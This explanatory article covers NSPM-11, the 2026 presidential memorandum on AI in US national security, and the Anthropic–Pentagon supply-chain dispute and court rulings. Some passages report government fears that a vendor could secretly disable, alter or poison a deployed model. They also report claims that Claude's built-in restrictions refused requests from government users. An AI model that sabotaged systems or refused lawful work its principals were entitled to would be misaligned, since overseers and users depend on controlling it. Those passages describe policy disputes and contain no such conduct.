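# NSPM-11: President Trump's 2026 memorandum on artificial intelligence in the US military and intelligence agencies

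## What the memorandum is, and the terms needed to read it

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) is a directive on artificial intelligence that President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026. In it he orders the US military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable AI models faster, to buy them from several companies at once, and to make sure that no company can disable or secretly alter a model that people rely on for their missions. He also rescinds President Joe Biden's directive on the same subject, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has seven sections: a statement of purpose, a policy in four "pillars" (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability), three sections of tasks, definitions, and general provisions. Eleven of the tasks have deadlines of 90 or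 120 days.

The memorandum drew attention mainly because of a dispute earlier in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over Anthropic's limits on military use. Many readers took the memorandum's new provisions on contracts as the government's response. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, describe a more general problem behind the dispute in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes that the government has come to depend on AI that private companies designed and own, and that the government could not build itself and would struggle to give up.

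Opinions differ on how much the memorandum changes. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called Biden's directive outdated and a burden on the adoption of AI. The privacy group EPIC agreed that the break was sharp but deplored it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, sees more continuity than change apart from the rhetoric. He is probably right about the language on human accountability, which Biden's directive also stressed, but not about the provisions on contracts.

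### The legal force of a presidential memorandum

A national security presidential memorandum (NSPM) is a written order from the president to officials who work under him. The Constitution does not expressly give presidents the power to issue such orders, but they have done so since George Washington. The name changes with the president. George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives and Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Trump revived his first-term name on the day he returned to office, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025), which replaced Biden's series. He also restarted the numbering, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, so there is an unrelated NSPM-11 from his first term.

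Trump addressed the 2026 memorandum to fifteen officials, including the Secretary of War, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. It binds these officials and the agencies they run, but does not directly bind Anthropic, OpenAI or any other company. It affects companies when an agency rewrites, ends or declines to sign a contract.

A statute, by contrast, passes through Congress and can bind anyone. A presidential directive has the force of law only where it rests on a power the president already holds, under Article II of the Constitution or by delegation from Congress (Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). In the leading case, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War so that a strike would not stop production. The Supreme Court struck the order down in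 1952 because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Justice Robert Jackson added a scale that courts still use, in which the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will.

Trump cites no particular statute as his authority for NSPM-11, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America". That is probably enough for most of the text, since a president telling the Pentagon to train its staff or revise its policies is managing his own branch of government. The order to end contracts with certain companies looks more open to legal challenge. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an executive order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers. But that case concerned domestic labor, and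 Richards notes that courts generally give presidents more room on national security. Trump also limited the order on contracts to what the law permits.

A memorandum of this kind has the same legal effect as an executive order. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) settled the executive branch's view that legal effect depends on the substance of the president's decision, not on what the document is called. The practical differences concern publication and secrecy. The government must normally publish an executive order in the Federal Register, its official journal, unless the order affects only federal agencies. It publishes a memorandum there only if the president determines that the memorandum has general applicability and legal effect. Many national security directives stay classified for years or decades.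 Trump released NSPM-11, but in section 3(d) he also ordered a classified annex, so some of the rules are not public.

A directive stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but any later president can change it with a signature. Trump ended NSM-25 and its associated guidance with one sentence, section 3(f). Richards shows how such reversals can make the terms of federal contracts unstable. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most contractors to post a notice that employees need not join a union; Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009. A company that redesigns its products to satisfy NSPM-11 likewise risks a later president changing the requirements. Congress could make the policy permanent by enacting it, or refuse to fund it. It can also cancel a directive that rests on power it delegated, but it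 would normally need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. One count that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

Section 7 sets the limits of the memorandum. Its clauses have consequences even though their wording is standard. Title 44 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, reproduces a Biden order on cybersecurity that ends in almost the same terms.

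- Nothing in the memorandum impairs the authority that the law gives to a department or its head, and officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law". Where an instruction in NSPM-11 collides with a statute on procurement or surveillance, the statute prevails.
- Everything is "subject to the availability of appropriations". Trump can tell agencies to plan secure computing centers for AI, as he does in section 4(b), but Congress has to supply the money.
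- The memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A citizen cannot sue an agency for breaking the promise in section 2(d) that it will not use AI for unlawful surveillance, and a company cannot sue because an agency gave it less than NSPM-11 seems to offer.

The last of these has a narrow effect. The citizen can still sue under the Constitution or a privacy statute, and the company can still sue under its contract or the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or unlawful agency decisions. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that this act does not apply to the president. Opponents of a presidential order therefore usually waited for an agency to act on it and then sued the agency, according to *Reviewing Presidential Orders*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review. Direct suits against presidential orders multiplied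 in Trump's first term, however. A company that loses its contract because of NSPM-11 would most naturally challenge the agency's decision to terminate the contract rather than the memorandum itself.

Compliance inside the government depends on the president's control over his officials. Trump set no penalty for missing a deadline. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), a staff article on the military affairs website Small Wars Journal, observes that he also created no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce the civil liberties commitments, which leaves them to commanders and agency heads. Officials sometimes let presidential orders lapse, so a passed deadline is weak evidence that anyone carried out the order. Wise's *Presidential Directives*, a study of how courts treat such orders, quotes a career budget official who over decades had found presidential directives "unknown, unrecognized, or ignored".

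### National security systems and the bodies in charge of them

Much of the memorandum turns on a legal category, the national security system. Under Title 44, this is an information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization uses or operates for it, and that meets one of two tests. One test looks at what the system does. It covers systems whose function, operation or use

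- involves intelligence activities;
- involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security;
- involves the command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.

Under the other test, a system qualifies if the procedures for classified information protect it at all times. Congress excluded routine business applications such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management only from the "critical to missions" item in the list, so a payroll system that those procedures always protect is still a national security system.

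Whether a system belongs to this category depends on its use and secrecy, not on who owns it. A language model that helps an office draft job advertisements on an unclassified network would ordinarily fall outside the category. The same model would fall inside it if it sorted intercepted messages for an analyst, even if a contractor owned the machines.

National security systems have their own security rules. For most federal computers, the Office of Management and Budget sets security policy and the Department of Homeland Security administers it. Homeland Security can issue binding directives, collect reports of security incidents and search other agencies' networks for intruders, with or without notice. These powers do not cover national security systems. Congress gave no reason in the statute, but it probably wanted to keep a civilian department from seeing into networks that carry war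 plans and the names of informants. Under the U.S. Code, the budget office's only functions for these systems are to oversee compliance and report to Congress, and agency heads must follow special standards issued in accordance with law and "as directed by the President." That phrase may be the best statutory support for Trump's order to write new AI rules for these systems, at least as far as the rules concern security.

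Trump gives most of his instructions to a wider group, the "national security enterprise". In section 6 he defines it as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, any other agency that builds or runs a national security system, and those that "otherwise serve a national security role". The last phrase is loose enough to take in parts of the Treasury or the Department of Energy. Five bodies carry most of the work:

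- The Pentagon, which since September 2025 also goes by the name Department of War. It fields weapons, buys on the largest scale, and must revise its own policy on autonomous weapons. Its head appears in the memorandum as the Secretary of War and in older statutes as the Secretary of Defense.
- The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies. The Director shares many of the Pentagon's tasks and must also give priority to collecting intelligence on foreign AI.
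- The National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Its director also serves as National Manager for National Security Systems, an office that under the U.S. Code must update cybersecurity requirements for intelligence agencies' systems at least every two years. The NSA's AI Security Center is to handle much of the contact with AI companies over security.
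- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and issues management rules for the whole executive branch. Its memorandum M-25-21 governs the use of AI in ordinary federal systems.
- The Committee on National Security Systems, a group of officials from across the government that issues security policy for those systems. Together with OMB it must write the policy for how agencies may use AI in them.

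Pairing OMB with the committee is a little unusual, because Congress largely kept OMB out of the security of these systems. Trump's stated aim is to keep the rules for secret and ordinary systems as consistent as is appropriate. The president's science and national security advisers oversee much of this work, coordinating some tasks and receiving reports on others.

### How an agency gets a frontier model

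A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, which fill a very large file. Anyone with that file and enough specialized computers can run the model. Agencies can get access to a frontier model in several ways, which differ in where the file is kept and who operates the computers.

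The simplest arrangement is for an agency to use the vendor's own servers. An official's request travels over a network to a data center that the vendor owns or rents, where the model runs and returns an answer. Businesses and the public use the same models in much the same way. The agency pays for access but never holds the weights.

For secret work, an agency can use a cloud company's classified region. This is a group of data centers that a firm such as Amazon or Microsoft runs for the government, cut off from the public internet and staffed by people with security clearances. A separate company, the vendor, makes the model and places a copy in the region, and officials use it from their classified networks.

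An agency can also store the weights on computers it controls inside a government network. It can download the weights of an "open-weight" model, which the developer has published, and transfer them to that network. If the weights are private, the developer must agree to provide a copy.

The choice among these arrangements affects who can switch a model off or change it, and so bears on Trump's central demand. This already matters in practice on classified networks. The Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their products on those networks, according to the White House fact sheet. A vendor may also reach the government as a subcontractor, with its model built into another company's product, and Trump's order on ending contracts covers that case too.

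The government can end a contract for default or for convenience. Termination for default means the contractor has failed to perform, and it may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. Termination for convenience means the government no longer wants the work, and it generally pays for what the contractor has already done. In section 3(b) of the memorandum, the White House directs agency heads to use these powers against companies that have repeatedly acted against the policies in section 2.

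## The Biden rules and their first revisions, October 2024 to January 2026

Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election that returned Trump to office. He had asked for a separate policy on national security a year earlier in Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI. The memorandum was nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 mandatory tasks for agencies.

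Many of those assignments aimed to get more AI into use. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), Biden gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to form a working group on buying AI, and gave the group 210 days to recommend changes to the procurement rules. He wanted to speed up purchases and give companies without experienced contracting teams a real chance of winning contracts. Departments also had to revise their hiring policies and speed up the approval of AI for national security systems. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, worried that the country could have the best AI and still lose by not putting it to use.

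Trump says in section 1 of NSPM-11 that previous administrations "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors", which is a little puzzling because Biden had asked for a wide range of AI systems and a competitive market. The complaint fits better with what happened on classified networks, where Anthropic's Claude was, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, the first commercial language model authorized.

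### Banned uses, high-impact uses and safeguards

Most of the limits were in a companion document of the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It applied whenever an agency used AI as part of a national security system. A committee of deputies at the National Security Council could amend it, which was easier than rewriting a presidential memorandum. Under the framework, agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

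- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion or similar traits;
- infer someone's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting staff;
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
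- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike, without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output, without a sufficient warning to the reader;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

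The two bans that contain the word "unlawfully" added little, because the law already forbade the conduct. The bans on emotion detection, unlabeled intelligence reports and untested casualty estimates went beyond existing law.

Agencies could pursue a much larger set of "high-impact" uses if they followed safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Some uses counted automatically, including tracking individuals in real time by biometrics alone, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and handling chemical, biological or nuclear materials that could be turned into weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, covered AI in weapons.

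Suppose an agency wanted a model to help decide whom to put on a terrorist watchlist. From April 2025, 180 days after the framework appeared, it first had to write down what the model was for, why it suited the task better than the alternatives, and how it might fail. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the model. It also had to judge the quality of the training data or, if it could not see the data, get a sufficient description from the vendor.

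The agency then had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have people who had not helped develop it evaluate it separately. It also had to check for unlawful discrimination, train the operators, guard against their tendency to trust the system too readily, and make clear which humans were accountable for the decisions. Once the system was running, the agency had to keep monitoring it and give staff a protected way to report misuse.

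Every agency also had to have a chief AI officer and a governance board, and to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact AI uses. Its oversight officials had to report at least once a year and make their reports public as far as secrecy allowed.

The chief AI officer could waive any of these minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver, but could not waive any of the nine bans. One permitted ground was that the practice would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which an agency under time pressure could probably have argued fairly often. But the officer could not delegate the decision and had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Yearly totals of waivers were to be made public.

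### Voluntary testing by a civilian institute

Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies on testing. The institute was a small civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Biden gave it 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It was to check whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The NSA and the Department of Energy were to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

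All of this depended on the companies' consent. John Miller of ITI, a trade group for large technology companies, thought the deadline was realistic because the institute was already working with developers, but he wondered how the testing would fit with the institute's testing guidance, which was due the same day (Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024)). Funding looked like a bigger problem. In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of reactions from a Georgetown University research center, Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight deliverables for an institute that lacked significant funding and staff.

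The institute's job was to find out whether a new model could be dangerous in anyone's hands. Biden had expressly excluded it from judging whether a model was suitable for the government's own national security work, and left that to the agency that wanted to use it. Vinh Nguyen later contrasted this arrangement with NSPM-11, which in his account brings testing in-house (Nguyen and Horowitz). The contrast is only partly right, because agencies were already responsible for judging whether a model suited their own work.

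### Criticism from both directions

Civil liberties groups thought the rules were too weak. Writing for Just Security, a law and policy site, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center both objected to the word "solely" in the ban on targeting people for exercising their rights, since an agency can nearly always point to another reason for watching someone. Toomey also noted that people harmed by an AI system would get neither notice nor a way to seek redress, although the rules for civilian agencies provided both.

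Their larger objection was that agencies would police themselves in secret. Ashley Deeks, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, pointed out that Biden required several reports to the White House but none to Congress. Patel added that outsiders could not tell which programs came under the national security rules and which under the civilian ones. I think this problem is too familiar in intelligence oversight to dismiss, because even a long list of safeguards is hard to rely on when only the agency and the White House can see whether anyone follows it.

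Others worried about speed. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted officials to keep reviewing the lists of banned and high-impact uses so that they did not unduly limit the military, since China would not respect American limits. Emelia Probasco of CSET complained that the process for licensing generative AI services was still too slow and that too few service members had seen what the technology could do. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security questioned the emphasis on frontier models, saying their returns for defense were uncertain. Breaking Defense reported, however, that by February 2026 the military had used Claude to plan combat operations against Venezuela and Iran.

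Biden's officials answered that clear rules would speed adoption. A senior official argued in Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) that people experiment less when they do not know what the law and policy allow. CSIS similarly argued that staff worried about their careers hold back when they fear breaking a rule they have never heard of. This is plausible for large bureaucracies, but in October 2024 the faster adoption was still a prediction.

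### Trump's first revisions, 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. NSM-25 survived because the repeal left in place what agencies had done under the order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which told his advisers to write an action plan and review everything officials had done under Biden's order, including NSM-25. It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump made a similar demand in section 2(d) of NSPM-11, which forbids the national security enterprise to develop or use AI to "embed ideological bias".

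The review's first large result in the civilian agencies came on 3 April 2025, when the Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's civilian rules, M-24-10, with M-25-21 (Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025)). In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Trump makes nearly the same charge in NSPM-11, citing "undue bureaucracy".

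The rules changed less than the language. Agencies still needed chief AI officers and inventories, and they still had to assess, test and monitor "high-impact" uses, according to HSToday's *OMB's New Memoranda Guide Responsible Use of AI in Federal Operations*. The trade publication MeriTalk judged that the new memoranda largely pursued the same goals as the old ones. In section 3(c) of NSPM-11, Trump names M-25-21 as a model for the national security agencies' new rules, to the extent appropriate. The idea of high-impact uses could therefore return to those agencies through the civilian memorandum, even though he had rescinded the Biden framework.

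M-25-21's repeal of M-24-10 in April 2025 also affected that framework, which had relied on an appendix of M-24-10 to define some high-impact uses, including facial recognition and social media monitoring. Shaw had foreseen that the repeal would keep the framework from incorporating these uses. Afterward, it was at best unclear whether they still counted as high-impact.

The action plan followed in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its three pillars were faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The ACLU called it a dangerous step backward for civil rights and civil liberties. One of the plan's main recommendations for the military was to build high-security data centers for defense and intelligence work. In section 4(b) of NSPM-11, Trump gives his advisers 90 days to plan such centers.

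### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, went considerably further. The Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI and data on 9 January 2026, and Hegseth gave a speech on them three days later (Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026)). In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), he ordered the whole department to become "AI-first". Three million civilian and military staff were to get leading models at every classification level. The newest models had to reach users within 30 days of public release, and a vendor's ability to meet that schedule became a primary criterion for future purchases. Trump also told agencies, in section 4(a) of NSPM-11, to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use, but he left out the 30-day limit.

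Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not found in a statute. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" he wanted removed. That reading is a little loose, since Hegseth deals with responsible AI separately, as something to redefine. His actual list of blockers may be more worrying, because it includes test and evaluation, which the Biden framework required for every high-impact use. (In NSPM-11 Trump asks for "rigorous" testing, so on this point he moved back toward Biden.)

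The two approaches also differ in how they weigh risk. The framework required an agency to compare the benefits and risks of each high-impact use and abandon the use if the benefits did not outweigh the risks. Hegseth decided in advance for the whole department that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

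The most consequential provision concerned contracts. AI companies usually attach usage policies to their models that forbid certain uses, including some that are legal. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models free from any such policies that may limit lawful military applications. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic's refusal to accept such language became the center of its dispute with the Pentagon.

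In section 2(c) of NSPM-11, Trump demands that no company have the capability to "prevent use of" an AI system that people depend on for their missions. This differs from a demand for "any lawful use", a phrase that does not appear in the memorandum, because a company could agree to every lawful use in a contract and still be able to switch the model off. The two demands overlap, though, because Trump allows agencies to achieve his goal through contract clauses.

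Hegseth had directed the use of "special hiring and pay authorities" and "novel talent programs" to recruit technical staff faster. In section 5(a), Trump extends this directive to other agencies almost word for word, including both of those phrases.

### What remained of the Biden framework in June 2026

On paper, nearly all of the Biden rules remained in force until 5 June 2026, including the nine bans, the minimum practices, the waiver process and the inventories. Neither the 2025 orders nor the Pentagon's strategy repealed NSM-25, and The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* notes that it still governed AI in national security until Trump replaced it. The exceptions were the parts that relied on other documents, such as the uses listed in M-24-10. The AI Safety Institute still existed, but the Commerce Department had renamed it the Center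 for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

It is much harder to establish how far agencies still followed the rules, and the inventories that might settle the question went to the White House. Shaw had pointed out that a president could informally tell agencies to stop carrying out parts of NSM-25 before issuing any formal document. Hegseth had ordered his department to bring all its existing AI policy guidance into line with his strategy. He had no power to repeal a presidential memorandum, but a program manager who read both documents in early 2026 would have had little doubt that his superiors cared more about Hegseth's strategy.

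Trump did not name the framework when he rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", but the phrase almost certainly covers it, since Biden had ordered the framework in NSM-25 itself. It is less certain whether the phrase covers guidance that individual departments had written. Section 3(e) tells agency heads to update their existing policies once the new guidance is out, which suggests that some of those policies stayed in place until then. M-25-21 and Directive 3000.09 also survived, because neither depended on NSM-25. But the government-wide list of banned uses lapsed at once, and Trump allowed 90 days for a policy to replace the framework.

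## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute of 2026

When Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract in January 2026, his department had already been arguing with Anthropic over such language for months. The fullest public account of the argument is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 27 August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin sided with Anthropic on nearly everything, but the two sides did not dispute most of the facts she set out.

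Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, from March 2025 and accessed it through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

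These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce its policy there.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. From 4 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded arguments and draft clauses by email.

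Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. His main worry about surveillance was that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". A better model could remove the objection to autonomous warfare, but probably not the one to surveillance.

### The ultimatum and the break

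Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk was hard to reconcile with declaring it essential to national security.

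Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no statutory authority to impose that ban and promised to sue. The Treasury, the State Department and several other civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days.

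The paperwork came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said "we are very close here". No American company had received such a designation before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

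### Two statutes written against sabotage

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so there were two lawsuits. The older statute, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalized electronics industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described these adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

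Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from these systems without following the usual procedure for barring a contractor. To do so, he must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

The other statute, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition also centers on sabotage and malicious functions, but it refers to "any person" where section 3252 refers to "an adversary", which makes it easier to apply to an American company. Hickey explains in Lawfare, a national security law publication, that a company contesting an exclusion must petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice.

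The government's lawyers described the designation more narrowly in court than Hegseth had in his post. Taken literally, the post barred a contractor such as Boeing from using Claude to plan airliner production. The lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this. They told the California court that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley. Under that reading, a contractor could still use Claude on other federal or commercial work, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon objected on some other ground.

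In the first weeks, before this narrow reading was available, contractors had Hegseth's post and a memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer, who gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and told it to write the ban into all current and future contracts. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers wrote to ask what the designation meant for them. One partner switched to a rival model for a non-defense contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

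### The California case

Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. The San Francisco suit, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, challenged the section 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders. Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* suspended all of them on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by any ordinary lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

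Lin's final ruling in August rested on several grounds, most prominently the First Amendment. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Some of the best evidence came from Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that Anthropic's risk level had gone up partly because the company was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Lin also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting without giving Anthropic notice of the accusations or a chance to answer them.

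Lin read section 3252 as covering covert acts such as hidden malicious code, not a company's open insistence on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. His notices to Congress did not discuss alternatives, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract, although Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

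The technical evidence damaged the government's case most. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses testified that it could do neither, and the government offered nothing to contradict them. A deployed model is a fixed file that Anthropic cannot access, and any replacement goes through Pentagon testing before use. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many software vendors could try that, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

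Anthropic lost one claim that bears on NSPM-11, that Trump had no power at all to order agencies to stop using a company's products. Lin found this argument too weak to succeed, so her ruling against his order rests on retaliation and the lack of notice. The ruling leaves open whether a president could give a similar order for a better reason and with fair procedure. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

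### The D.C. Circuit case

In Anthropic's second suit, three judges, Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against letting judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. This left Anthropic with one designation suspended and another in force.

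At the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Judge Henderson spoke of "spectacular overreach", but the other two judges seemed more troubled that an AI model is a "black box" whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect.

The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk of the kind the 2018 act covers. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military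 operation abroad. The majority thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. It also thought judges should not weigh the risks themselves, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance. Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The different wording of the two statutes explains only part of why the courts differed. They also disagreed about free speech. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions. But Lin had noted that the government told her it feared hidden changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which suggests that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had signed. The two courts also weighed the same incidents differently. Lin's record contains one case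 of refused requests, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic helped fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the overseas operation.

Critics said the majority had stretched the law. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objects that the majority took the meanings of key terms from a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The trade group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warned of uncertainty for all contractors. CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern is reasonable. If the statute requires no bad motive, it could seemingly apply to any software supplier that resists the government's demands.

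On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Full-court rehearings are rare, so even three cases are informative.

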